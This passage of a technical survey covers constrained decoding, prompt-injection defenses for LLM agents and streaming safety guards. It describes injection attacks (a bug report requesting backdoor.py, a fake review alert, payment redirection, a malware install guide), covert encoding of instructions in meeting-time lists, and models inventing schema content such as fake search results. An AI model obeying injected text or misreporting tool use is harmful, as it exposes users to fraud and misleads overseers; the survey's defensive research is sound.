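*Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by much of the same team, combines both steps in a single call. The model writes freely until it produces a trigger token, and from then on the software masks any token the grammar forbids. In one example, the model works out that a dancer's partner is Helga, but the question asks for the letter of an option. The grammar allows only a letter, and the model correctly writes "A".

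When an opening brace triggers the JSON mask, a brace in the middle of the reasoning cuts the reasoning off. Triggering the mask only on the end-of-text token almost eliminated this problem. The table compares this version with a JSON grammar that covered the whole output, including a field for reasoning.

| Task and model | Grammar throughout | Free text, then a second model | Free text, then the grammar |
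|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 48.9% | 74.7% | 77.9% |
| GSM8K, Gemma 2 9B | 84.2% | 86.5% | 86.9% |
| Last letters, Llama 3 8B | 28.0% | 70.1% | 70.3% |
| Last letters, Gemma 2 9B | 39.0% | 56.8% | 58.4% |

A strict format can lower accuracy even when the model reasons freely before answering. In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026), a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 63.2% of a set of competition mathematics problems without a format. A mask on its final answer alone reduced this to 51.2%. When the model wrote a complete free draft and a second small model put it into the format, the score was 62.6%. The proof rules out such a loss if the grammar accepts the answer as the model would have written it, so the required notation may be the cause. For instance, mathematical answers often contain backslashes, which JSON requires the model to double.

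Free reasoning also leaves part of the output unrestricted, and the application has to keep that part away from customers and from any program that acts on the output. The application must also make sure that the mask turns on. Štulc and Drchal point out that some models may skip the reasoning and answer at once. Software that waits for the marker at the end of the reasoning would then leave the whole answer unmasked. For these models, Štulc and Drchal's first mask allows only the marker that opens the reasoning or a legal beginning of the answer.

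### Valid output with wrong values

Without a mask, a model that handles a task badly often produces broken output, which the parser rejects. A mask removes this warning. In Ray's main test, three models of 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters solved small puzzles in arithmetic, logic and similar subjects. Enforcing a schema with room only for the answer raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%. The share that was both valid and correct barely changed, from 12% to 11%, but the share that was valid and wrong, which an application checking only validity would accept, rose from 49.5% to 88.9%.

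*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) examines which errors a mask can fix. It tested five models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, including extracting data from receipts and calling functions. Every model produced only valid output with both Outlines and XGrammar.

| Model | Valid, no mask | Content score, no mask | Content score, XGrammar |
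|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 92.9% | 0.871 | 0.943 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 78.6% | 0.771 | 0.986 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.6% | 0.777 | 0.991 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 92.9% | 0.929 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3 4B | 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The mask fully fixed type errors. Two models had written prices as text, such as "$4.98", and when the grammar forced them to write numbers, the numbers were right. But the mask could not help a model that misunderstood the task. One task required a web search and an email, and Qwen3 0.6B called only the search function, with or without a mask. Its output was still valid because the schema required at least one call, not both. Llama 3.2 1B made both calls and received full marks, although the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

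Chavan concludes that the remaining errors of meaning depend on model size. The table only weakly supports this. The smallest model did worst under the mask, but the gap between the 1B and 3B Llama models is tiny, and 14 tasks are too few to establish a trend.

Large models also put wrong values into valid objects. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting data from articles, scanned documents and meetings, all supplied as text. GPT-5.4, which ranked first overall, fitted the schema 99.3% of the time but got only 79.8% of the values right. The best score for any model was 83% on articles and 23.7% on meeting transcripts. The scoring was strict ("United States" counted as wrong where the reference answer was "American"), and the models ran with little or no reasoning. The researchers' company also has its own model in the ranking.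 Even with these caveats, a valid object is weak evidence that its contents are correct.

### Tool calls that the grammar blocks

A JSON grammar, as mentioned earlier, blocks the tags that some models use to call tools. In *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, an assistant had to research a company that wanted to buy LED lights. It could search the web and a knowledge base, and each model ran under three conditions:

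- With the tools and no schema, every model called a tool in every run.
- With the schema and no tools, the models nearly always produced valid JSON.
- With both, the six open-weight models never called a tool. They were GPT-OSS-20B, Nemotron 3 Super and four Qwen models, with 20 to 397 billion parameters. The closed model GPT-5.4 mini still called its tools every time.

The Qwen models' tags begin with "<", which JSON allows only inside quoted strings. Inspection of the masks in the paper confirmed that they block these tags. Blocked tokens probably explain the other two families too, but the paper did not trace those families separately.

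Each condition had only five runs, mostly with the same inquiry, but more than 200 further inquiries to one of the Qwen models gave the same result. A schema with one to three fields blocked tool calls as completely as one with more than twenty. Telling the model to use a tool didn't help, nor did the API setting that requires a tool call or fine-tuning on up to 6,000 examples. Fine-tuning changes the logits, but the mask overrides them afterwards.

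The models filled in the form anyway. One left the lists of findings empty, while another gave "Simulated Web Search Results" as the buyer's background. In some outputs, the model set the `need_search` field to true but didn't search. Software that checked only the format of the JSON would have accepted all of these outputs.

Splitting the work into two passes raised the share of runs with tool calls from 0 to 100%, and all the final answers were still valid JSON. In the first pass, the model could call tools and had no schema. In the second, it had the tool results in its context and had to follow the schema, but could no longer call tools. This requires an extra model call and a longer context. A grammar that allows either a tool call or the final JSON should also work, and TagDispatch can express part of such a grammar, but the paper did not test this.

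### When "none of these" is missing

An assistant that chooses tools must also recognise when no tool fits. If the mask allows only the names of ten tools, "none of these" has a probability of zero, and the model has to name a tool even if the customer has asked a legal question and the tools report the weather. Whoever supplies the grammar decides whether the model can express a refusal, so the grammar must come from a trusted party.

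Janghoon Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, tested whether models still decline when the list does include that option. The test used 200 requests, each in two versions. One version offered ten tools including a suitable one, and the other offered ten unsuitable tools. The prompt told the model to answer "None" if no tool applied. Three Qwen3 models received identical prompts under three conditions:

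1. The model could write up to 256 tokens freely.
2. The software stopped the model at the end of the first line.
3. The software also masked every answer except the ten tool names and "None".

The middle condition matters because a grammar both limits the tokens and ends the answer early. A reader who compared only the free and masked conditions would attribute both effects to the mask.

| Model and language of the request | Correct refusals, free | Correct refusals, one line | Correct refusals, masked | Correct tool, free | Correct tool, masked |
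|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, English | 65.0% | 59.0% | 35.5% | 26.0% | 43.0% |
| 0.6B, Korean | 64.0% | 44.0% | 63.5% | 18.5% | 38.5% |
| 1.7B, English | 77.0% | 74.5% | 50.5% | 33.8% | 45.0% |
| 1.7B, Korean | 73.0% | 61.5% | 48.5% | 30.9% | 41.0% |
| 4B, English | 57.0% | 57.0% | 48.2% | 12.9% | 72.5% |
| 4B, Korean | 58.2% | 57.7% | 59.7% | 6.0% | 68.7% |

Compared with free generation, the mask significantly reduced correct refusals in four of the six cases, by up to 29.5 points, but improved the choice of tool in all six. The 4B model scored so low on tool choice in free generation because it often named several tools, which counted as wrong. For the smallest model in Korean, stopping after one line lowered the score by 20 points, and adding the mask then raised it by 19.5. A before-and-after comparison would have shown a change of only half a point.

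Lee also examined the 698 cases in which the mask turned a wrong one-line answer into a correct refusal. In 545 of them, the unmasked output contained no readable answer. None of the 698 were cases where the model had already made the right decision and only broken a scoring rule. Lee concludes that the mask repairs unreadable output and does not improve the model's judgement. Lee acknowledges that the overall scores also fit a simpler explanation, which is that the mask may help most wherever the model was making the most mistakes, whatever their cause.

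Refusals fell even though "None" was on the list, probably because most of the lost refusals had been worded differently. The scoring also accepted answers such as "There is no suitable tool: None", but the mask blocks that opening and makes the model choose immediately among eleven options, ten of which are tools. The bare "None" did not become less likely, since masking never lowers the probability of a permitted answer. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) reports a similar loss for Qwen2.5-3B, whose score on requests that no tool fitted fell from 83.6% to 60.9% with "None" among the allowed names.

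An explicit option to decline is therefore necessary, but small models may not use it often enough. It is unclear how far this applies to larger models. The loss was smallest for the 4B model, and Lee's prompts did not use the chat format these models normally use. Developers can check this by testing requests that no tool fits and counting correct refusals separately from correct tool choices.

The shop's assistant may always reply in text, so it can decline in its own words as long as the grammar allows free text. If a developer forces every output to be a tool call, the assistant can no longer do this. The list of tools then needs an entry such as `no_action(reason)`, with a free-text field for the reason, and the application has to pass that reason on to the customer or a member of staff.

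## Limiting agents' actions and data by permission and source

A well-formed tool call can still be unauthorised. `refund(1182, 60)` has the right format in all three of the shop's conversations, but only Ben is entitled to the refund. The developer therefore has to restrict calls by permission, which depends on who is asking and what has already happened. An agent that reads emails, reviews or web pages also needs restrictions by source, because whoever wrote the text may be trying to control the agent.

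### Prompt injection

A model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one sequence of tokens, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by putting instructions into content that the model processes, and the model follows them. The attacker may be the user or the author of a document that the agent reads. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that has to fix the problems in a bug report. The report contains a complaint about an insecure hash function and a request for a file called `backdoor.py`, and the agent sets out to address both.

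Training a model to ignore injected instructions and screening its input with a detector both make attacks harder, but neither gives a guarantee. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) look for systems that stay secure even if the model itself is vulnerable. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action, so the agent must be permitted fewer actions from then on.

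One way to limit an agent's actions is to fix its plan before it reads any data. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, the agent commits to one call that reads the calendar and one that emails the boss's address. Instructions hidden in a calendar entry can't add another call or change the address, but they can still rewrite the body of the email. A stricter agent only picks from a list of ready-made actions, such as sending the customer a link to their last order, and never sees the results.

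### A model that reads and a model that acts

Some agents need to extract information from untrusted text before they can act. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a design for this that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. It uses two models and a piece of ordinary software, the orchestrator:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request, plans the work and calls tools. It never sees untrusted text.
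2. When it needs something from such a text, for example an email address, it has a quarantined model find it. The quarantined model has no tools.
3. The orchestrator stores the answer and gives the privileged model only a name for it, such as `$VAR$`.
4. The privileged model uses the name in a tool call, and the orchestrator fills in the real value when the tool runs.

An injection may take over the quarantined model completely, but the privileged model never reads the result and so cannot follow any instructions in it.

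Kim, Choi and Lee (2025) built such a system, called PFI, in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*. It replaces each piece of untrusted data with an ID such as `#DATA0`. Its trusted and untrusted agents have different access tokens, the credentials that services such as Google Drive check. If the untrusted agent follows an injected instruction to open a private file, the file service denies it access.

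Models from 2024 often handled the IDs badly. On tasks that an ordinary agent completed and Kim and colleagues' agent did not, 76% of the failures came from invalid IDs or poor queries to the untrusted agent. Newer models may well do better, but under this design even a better privileged model can't base a decision on text it never sees. A bug-fixing agent that isn't allowed to read the bug report, for example, has to guess what is broken.

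### Which data types may cross

Type-directed privilege separation, the method of Jacob and colleagues, lets the quarantined model pass information to the privileged one, but only as four types of data:

- **Integers**, which contain no words and therefore no written instruction.
- **Floating-point numbers**, for the same reason.
- **Booleans**, which are either true or false.
- **Choices from a fixed list**, whose entries the developer has written and checked beforehand.

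The quarantined model can combine several values in an object or a short array, which Jacob and colleagues call a handoff. A handoff may not include free text, but the quarantined model can still store text under a name, as in Willison's design.

Structured output enforces the handoff's schema. An attacker who controls the quarantined model can choose which permitted values it returns, but the mask rules out everything else. This gives constrained decoding a new use as a security boundary. Some engines silently enforce only part of a schema, so ordinary code should validate every handoff before it reaches the privileged model.

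Nothing restricts the flow in the other direction. The quarantined model may read anything, since it cannot choose any actions.

### Shopping, scheduling and bug fixing

Jacob and colleagues built an ordinary agent and a protected one for each of three tasks.

In the shopping task, the agent searches a store for a product that fits the user's request. Reviews come from strangers, so the quarantined model reads each one and returns two integers from 0 to 10, rating how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. The privileged agent sees the median of each score, the number of reviews and the rest of the product page. In the attack, a review of the right product contains a fake safety alert saying that the item is a banned substance and that the agent must leave the page.

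A scheduling agent arranges a meeting by email and can access the user's calendar. A quarantined model turns the other person's emails into a list of proposed times, each from a fixed set of hourly slots. It also stores the meeting's description under a name that the privileged agent can use without reading the text. In the attack, the other person asks for the user's whole calendar, including the event descriptions.

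For bug fixing, the quarantined model reads the bug report, explores a copy of the code and returns a category from a list of about 50, an estimate of the fix's difficulty, and the suspicious places in the code. It identifies each place by a file number, line numbers and a role from a fixed list. A planner that has never seen the report writes three possible plans in plain language. A judge that has seen the report picks one, but may return only the plan's number. The privileged agent then repairs a clean copy of the code. The attack is a request for an unrelated file in the main directory.

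| Task and model | Tasks completed, ordinary | Tasks completed, protected | Attacks that worked, ordinary | Attacks that worked, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling, GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, since the attacker's words never reach the agent that acts. The shopping benchmark can hardly show how much usefulness an agent loses by not reading reviews, because it scores a purchase by its attributes and price and originally had no reviews (GPT-4o wrote them for the experiment). Scheduling suits the method because a meeting time fits into a fixed list without losing information. Bug reports do lose information this way, and the protected agent solved 81 of the 180 problems while the ordinary one solved 123. Jacob and colleagues attribute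 the loss to the natural-language context that real bug reports provide.

### How much an attacker can still say

A choice among $N$ values carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits of information, which roughly measures how much an attacker can still communicate. The calendars in the scheduling test have nine hourly slots on each of seven days, or 63 in all, so one proposed time carries at most $\log_2 63 \approx 6$ bits. A review score from 0 to 10 has 11 possible values and carries at most about 3.5 bits, and the judge's choice among three plans carries at most about 1.6 bits. By comparison, 100 characters of lowercase letters and spaces can carry about 475 bits.

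Arrays have to be short because each added element lets them carry more information. With 63 possible meeting times, an attacker could assign one to each letter, digit and some punctuation marks. A list of 200 meeting times could then spell out a 200-character instruction, and a capable privileged model might notice the code and read it. A list of at most five times carries only about 30 bits. Jacob and colleagues therefore cap the length of arrays. Integers need a cap too, because a number with unlimited digits can encode a text of any length.

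However, the number of bits is a poor measure of the possible harm. If the shop refunds damaged goods automatically, anyone who can get a single "arrived damaged" boolean set to true can collect $60.

### False data of the right type

Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent deception. A false bug report can send the agent to the wrong files, and a seller who writes most of a product's reviews can set the median score, because a schema check accepts a score of 10 even if it is false.

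Kim and colleagues call this kind of attack data injection. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to look up a program's installation guide and follow it. The agent finds a fake guide whose commands install malware. The guide doesn't need to contain hidden instructions for the agent, because the user has already told the agent to follow it.

PFI tracks where data goes and asks the user before untrusted data enters the final answer or a tool call that the untrusted agent could not have made itself. It also asks before the trusted agent treats untrusted text as instructions. Each alert includes the data, its source and its intended use.

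Kim and colleagues tested four models on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks in which tool results can contain attacks. At least one attack succeeded on 39 to 81% of the tasks with an ordinary agent, depending on the model, and on none with PFI. PFI also doubled the share of tasks that the agent completed without falling for an attack, from 28% to 56%. But an attack counted as blocked whenever the system alerted the user, so the success rate is zero only if the user always refuses. With about 1.5 alerts per task, some users will start approving them without reading. PFI also increased the time per task by 63% and nearly doubled the number of tokens.

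### Rules about the order of actions

Agent-C, the system of Kamath and colleagues that requires a customer lookup before an order lookup, restricts an action according to what came before it. It keeps a trace, a list of every tool call with its arguments, its result and the relevant facts at the time. The developer writes rules in a small language that can state, for example, that one call must come before another, that one must follow another, or that a condition holds for every call to a tool. When the model proposes a call:

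1. The software adds the call to a copy of the trace and looks up the facts that the rules mention, such as who owns the order.
2. A solver checks whether the extended trace can still be continued in a way that satisfies every rule.
3. If it can, the call runs. Otherwise the software discards the call and the model tries again. After several failures, the model gets an error message.

The second step works like a monitor for a grammar. If a rule requires the agent to close every file it opens, the agent may open a file but cannot finish properly until that file is closed.

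With an open-weight model, the software can back up to the start of the faulty call. It can't access all of a closed model's token probabilities, so there it has to request a whole new response. Qwen3-8B completed 42.1% of the retail tasks with backtracking and 36.5% with new requests, and always complied with the policy under both methods.

Kamath and colleagues also compared their system with two other safeguards. DynaGuard uses a second language model to judge whether a call follows the written policy. AgentSpec enforces formal rules, but they can't refer to facts held by the tools, such as an order's payment method. The table gives the retail results for Qwen3-32B. The last column comes from 17 additional tasks in which the customer wants something forbidden.

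| Safeguard | Followed the policy | Completed the task within the policy | Did what the malicious customer wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 13.7% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 19.6% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 2.0% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 0% |

Without a safeguard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did what the malicious customer wanted in 5 of these 17 cases (29.4%). The set is small, but it shows that a model that usually follows a policy may break it when a customer pushes.

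Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, attach a contract to each tool instead of writing rules about the whole trace. The software keeps a trusted state $S$, a list of named facts with their types. Each tool $t$ has a precondition $P_t$, which the state must satisfy before the agent may call the tool. A ranking model scores the candidate tools, and the software removes those whose preconditions fail and rescales the rest:

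$$p^*(t) = \frac{p_{\text{rank}}(t)\,\mathbf{1}[S \models P_t]}{\sum_{t'} p_{\text{rank}}(t')\,\mathbf{1}[S \models P_{t'}]}$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[S \models P_t]$ is 1 if the state satisfies the precondition and 0 otherwise. This is the same masking as before, applied to whole tools instead of tokens.

Suppose the shop adds a product search that anyone may use, and the ranking model gives `refund` a probability of 0.7, `show_order` 0.2 and the search 0.1. If nobody has logged in, both order tools are unavailable and the search's probability rises to 1. The agent would then answer a refund request by searching the catalogue. As with any list of tools, the developer has to include an option to do nothing.

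ToolGate checks the result of a tool call against a postcondition, and only a result that passes may change the trusted state. A malformed order record would fail this check, but a well-formed record with the wrong owner could pass and be treated as trusted.

ToolGate did better than five other methods on most measures. With GPT-5.2, for example, it completed 45.5% of tasks on managing code repositories, compared with 39.4% for the next best method. These results suggest that contracts help agents finish their work, but the tests contained no attacks, so they don't measure whether contracts keep attackers out.

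### Authorised values for arguments

In *Only What You've Signed Up For* (Cardei, Pinto and colleagues, 2026), the restriction applies while the model is still writing the call. Their method, CoDA, works with diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over many passes. A policy for each task lists the tools the agent may use and limits sensitive arguments, such as recipients, to authorised values. On every pass, the software does the following:

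1. It takes the model's current prediction of the complete text.
2. It finds the tool names and sensitive arguments in that prediction.
3. It suppresses the tokens that would produce an unauthorised value there.
4. It passes the corrected prediction to the next round of refinement.

The check has to cover complete values. If the only permitted recipients are Alice and Bob, and the tokenizer splits them into "Al" + "ice" and "B" + "ob", approving tokens one by one would also allow "Alob". CoDA stores the complete names in a trie to prevent this. When it corrects a tool's name, it also has the model rewrite the arguments, since the original ones may belong to the old tool.

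Correcting the prediction on every pass lets the model adapt the rest of the text to the correction. When Cardei and colleagues applied the same policies only on the last pass, the share of banking tasks completed under attack fell from 44% to zero.

In one banking task, the user asks the agent to update an address from a file that also contains an instruction to redirect a recurring payment to another account. The unprotected agent did both, while the agent with CoDA only updated the address. CoDA's policy comes from the user's request alone, before the agent opens the file, so the attacker's wording cannot change it.

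Cardei and colleagues tested this with adaptive attacks, in which the attacker could try up to 100 versions of an injection on each task and improve them after seeing how the agent behaved. The table gives the results for the model DiffusionGemma on AgentDojo.

| Tasks | Attacks that worked, no policy | Attacks that worked, human-checked policy | Attacks that worked, model-written policy | Tasks completed, no policy | Tasks completed, human-checked policy |
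|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | 95.2% | 0% | 0% | 62.9% | 66.7% |
| Workspace | 28.6% | 0% | 0% | 50.0% | 51.7% |
| Travel | 74.1% | 0% | 0% | 25.2% | 68.8% |
| Banking | 77.8% | 0% | 9.0–12.5% | 54.2% | 44.4% |

People revised the human-checked policies over several rounds, partly by testing them on the benchmark, so these results are a best case. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 wrote the other policies in a single attempt, at about one to four cents each.

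The failures in banking probably have to do with missing values. If a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a certain file, the recipient's account number appears only in that file, so CoDA cannot derive an authorised value from the request. In the banking tasks, CoDA then drops the limit on the recipient, and the agent may send money to any account, including one that an attacker has supplied. In the travel and workspace tasks, CoDA instead withholds the tool until it has an authorised value. Cardei and colleagues don't trace the individual failures to the banking rule, but the rule is the same dangerous default as letting an empty grammar slot accept any order number.

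### The refund rule and the facts behind it

Suppose Ben has logged in and complains about order 1182 in a long message, with a letter from the courier attached. The shop could combine these methods:

1. A quarantined model reads the message and the letter. It returns whether Ben wants a refund and a reason from a list of four: damaged, late, wrong item or other. Together these carry 3 bits.
2. The login session supplies Ben's identity, and the database supplies the order's owner and whether the shop has already refunded it.
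3. If the rules allow a refund, the application offers the `refund` tool with 1182 as the only possible order number.
4. The program that moves the money repeats the checks before it pays.

At worst, an instruction hidden in the courier's letter could trigger a refund that Ben didn't ask for or give a false reason for a refund.

These restrictions depend on the facts that the software consults. If the login session belongs to the wrong person, every check can work correctly and still enforce the wrong permitted set. A missing fact can do as much damage by making the software too restrictive. For example, Stateful CARS excluded every valid trajectory because its state left out the ownership result.

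Kamath and colleagues' example rule for order lookups treats a customer as identified once a search by email address has found an account, which is a much weaker check than the login the shop requires. If Ana types Ben's email address, the solver will approve a lookup of Ben's order, and the agent will still score 100% on conformance.

Some retail rules require the customer's explicit consent. In the tests of Agent-C, the agent records this consent in the trace by calling a tool named `action_confirmed`. If the model misreads "let me think about it" as a yes and calls the tool, the rule counts as satisfied. Requiring the customer to press a button would record consent more reliably.

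For gift cards, the formal version of the refund policy requires only that the payment method's name contain "gift_card". This condition alone would also accept a stranger's gift card, so the refund tool has to check who owns the card.

Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the tools' data between a check and the action that depends on it. If Ben opens two chats at once, the agent in each could find that order 1182 has not been refunded, and both could then pay. To prevent this, the database has to check the order's status and record the refund in a single step.

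CoDA takes authorised values from the user's request because it treats the user as trusted. The shop can't trust its users, so it can't take authorised values from their requests, and only a tool result may add an order number to the environment.

Labels for the source of data can also go out of date as the data moves. The scheduling agent of Jacob and colleagues copies the other person's description of the meeting into the user's calendar without reading it, which is safe at the time. But in one of the examples for PFI, the user has marked the calendar as trusted, and the trusted agent reads its entries directly. If the same user ran both agents, the other person's description could enter the calendar through the scheduling agent and reach PFI's trusted agent as trusted data, along with any instructions it contains. PFI has a label for tools that pass data through, which preserves the data's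 original trust level, but the tool's developer has to know that the calendar needs it.

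## Classifiers that steer or stop generation under a stated policy

Checks on tool calls do not cover an assistant's free text. In the gift-card conversation from *LedgerAgent*, software blocked the refund, but the customer had already read the assistant's promise of one. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) cites the case of Air Canada, which had to honour refunds that its chatbot had offered by mistake.

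No grammar can express a rule such as "promise no refund that the shop's policy forbids", because a promise can take any wording. For example, "You'll see the money on your card by Friday" promises a refund without using the word. A classifier, usually a language model trained for the purpose, can estimate how likely a text is to break such a rule. Software can then use the estimate to change the probabilities of the next tokens, or to stop the output when the estimate gets too high.

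### Weighting tokens by a classifier's estimate

Let $x$ be the text so far, $v$ a possible next token and $C$ the event that the finished text complies with the policy. Bayes' rule gives the probability of $v$ among compliant texts:

$$P(v \mid x, C) = \frac{p(v \mid x)\,P(C \mid xv)}{P(C \mid x)}$$

The denominator is the same for every token, so a token's new probability is proportional to its old one times the chance that the finished text will comply if that token is chosen. The exact correction for masks has the same form, with validity in place of compliance. But a classifier only estimates compliance, even when the text is finished, whereas a parser can determine whether a finished text is valid.

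Suppose a pharmacy's AI assistant may discuss medicines but must not give dosages. It has written "For a headache, adults usually take", and two tokens could come next.

| Next token | Model's probability | Estimated chance of compliance | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `400` | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 25% |
| `ibuprofen` | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 75% |

The estimate for `ibuprofen` is only 0.6 because the model may continue with "400 mg". The token `400` still has a one-in-four chance of being chosen. With exact estimates this would do no harm, since later steps would steer the reply into one of the few compliant endings. A real classifier makes errors at every step, so the restriction stays soft. Developers can strengthen it by raising the estimates to a power. Squaring them cuts the probability of `400` to 2.7%, but the resulting probabilities no longer follow Bayes' rule.

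GeDi (2020) and FUDGE (2021) established this approach for properties such as topic, tone and formality. GeDi compared the probabilities that a small language model gave each token with and without the desired property, which produced estimates for the whole vocabulary at once. FUDGE trained a classifier on unfinished texts, labelled by how each text turned out, and scored only the most likely next tokens to save time. The classifier that Özgü and colleagues added to a grammar mask in 2026 builds directly on this method and gets its labels from the parser.

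Weighting requires access to the model's logits and an estimate for every candidate token. Activation steering needs deeper access because it changes the numbers inside the network. A classifier that only reads the output needs one estimate per generated token and works with any model. This probably explains why recent safety systems tend to let the model write, check the text and go back if necessary.

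Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, combined CARE, a method from the same year, with their own classifier. The software holds back a buffer of 40 tokens. If the classifier flags the text, the software goes back, prompts the model to reconsider and lets it try again, up to five times. On prompts meant to elicit harmful answers, the share of safe answers from the small model Qwen3-4B rose from 47.5% to 85.7% according to one automated judge, and from 64.7% to 95.7% according to another. Going back made users wait for 70 extra tokens on average. When the model reasoned before answering, the share of safe answers rose only to 72% according to the first judge, and the wait was 101 tokens.

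### Why an unfinished answer is hard to judge

Most chat applications stream their answers, displaying the text as the model writes it. A guard model is a separate classifier that judges text against a policy. It has more context if it waits for the complete answer, but by then the user may have read it. A streaming guard judges the unfinished answer and can stop generation.

It is hard to decide when to stop generation because the same opening can lead to very different answers. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which could continue as a refusal, a textbook overview or a usable procedure. A guard that stops generation there will cut off some legitimate answers, but waiting for certainty will let part of the procedure through.

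The training data needs a label for every token, and people rarely agree on the exact token where harm begins. Zhao and colleagues automated the labelling for their streaming guard, Qwen3Guard-Stream:

1. For every beginning of a harmful answer, several language models write continuations.
2. A guard that reads complete answers judges the results. If at least 85% are unsafe or controversial, the beginning becomes a candidate.
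3. Another model judges the beginning by itself, without guessing what comes next.
4. The first token that passes both tests marks the start of the harm, and every token from there on gets the harmful label.

The second step uses sampling to estimate the same probability that appears in Bayes' rule. On its own, it would place the start too early, because some models continue harmless beginnings with harmful text. The third step checks whether the text has already broken the policy rather than whether it will.

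Qwen3Guard-Stream scores each token as it is generated and flags an answer after two suspicious tokens in a row. In about 86% of 813 answers, the first flag fell in the sentence that human annotators had picked. Reasoning traces were harder, and in about 67% of 569 outputs that included them, the guard detected the problem within the first 128 tokens.

### Judging the question instead of the answer

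HaloGuard 2.0 also scores every token. It stops the answer if one token's probability of harm reaches 0.975, or if two consecutive tokens each reach 0.70. Its first version learned to judge the user's prompt and ignore the answer. This worked in training because 97.8% of the unsafe answers in the data were harmful from the first token.

Lenin and colleagues detected this with 332 matched pairs. Each pair contains two answers to the same prompt, one that turns harmful partway through and one that stays safe. The guard classified both answers correctly in only 13.9% of pairs. It flagged both in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe answer, which should sometimes have happened if it had been misclassifying answers based on their content. On the harmful answers, its first flag typically came 40 tokens before the harm.

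More safe examples did not fix this. Relabelling 19,033 borderline answers as safe halved the false alarms but lowered recall, the share of harmful answers caught, by 17 points. An early set of matched pairs raised the score on the pair test to 88% but barely changed the results on public benchmarks. Different models had written the safe and harmful answers in that set, so the guard had probably learned to tell the models apart. In the final set of 106,043 answers, one model wrote both halves of each pair, and about half of the harmful answers began safely.

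The released guard averages the weights of the original and the retrained version. Its F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of harmful answers caught with the share of flags that are correct, rose from 72.8 to 83.6 across six benchmarks. The best version of Qwen3Guard-Stream scores 81.0. Lenin and colleagues designed the new training data partly around errors on those same benchmarks, which gives their guard an advantage in the comparison even though they excluded the test items themselves. Across the benchmarks, it flagged 14.3% of the safe answers and missed 19.5% of the harmful ones.

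Averaging also made the guard miss more harm that began partway through an answer. In an earlier round, the averaged guard caught 47.6% of such harm, while the retrained version alone caught 72.6% but had a lower F1. Catching this late harm is the main reason to have an output guard, since a check on the prompt can catch many of the other cases before the model writes anything.

Lenin and colleagues report that the guard takes 0.37 milliseconds per token when it checks 64 answers at once. This figure measures throughput across the whole batch. The delay at each step was 23.7 milliseconds, so the guard can check about 42 tokens per second in each answer. If the model generates text faster than that, it has to wait for the guard, or some text reaches the user unchecked.

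### Checking a sentence before showing it

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks complete sentences instead of tokens. The application holds each sentence in a buffer and displays it only after the guard has cleared it. The model writes the next sentence during the check, so most of the checking adds no delay.

The table averages their results over four public benchmarks and excludes the one they built. A false alarm is a safe answer that the guard flagged at any point.

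| Guard | Harmful answers flagged within two sentences | Average sentence of first flag | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentGuard (4B) | 90.7% | 1.7 | 8.1% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream (8B) | 77.8% | 4.8 | 8.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (8B), designed for complete answers | 84.3% | 3.4 | 11.8% |
| GPT-5.5, prompted as a guard | 75.2% | 3.4 | 20.5% |

SentGuard is clearly faster than Qwen3Guard-Stream at flagging harm, but not much better at avoiding false alarms on safe answers. Much of its lead comes from one benchmark, WildGuardTest, where it flagged 88.7% within two sentences, compared with 52.8% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. The measure counts any early flag, even one raised before the harm appears, so a guard that judged only the prompt could score well. SentGuard's false alarm rate of 4.5% on WildGuardTest suggests that it also judges the answer, because that benchmark contains many safe answers to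 harmful prompts.

An 8% false-alarm rate would be too high for an ordinary shop. If one reply in 1,000 broke the policy, the guard would stop about 80 good replies for each bad one it caught. The benchmarks contain many sensitive questions, so the rate should be much lower on questions about parcels, but a developer has to measure it on real conversations.

Yu and colleagues estimated the delay by replaying recorded answers, which averaged 160 tokens in 16 pieces. One check took 36 milliseconds, so pausing the model for every check would add 576 milliseconds to an average answer. With the buffer, the added delay was 36 milliseconds at speeds of up to 160 tokens per second and about 103 milliseconds at 320. The user also has to wait for the model to finish the first sentence.

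Token-level guards can also withhold text. Lenin and colleagues recommend a short buffer for the most serious policies, because without one the user sees everything generated between the start of the harm and the flag.

### When withholding is exact

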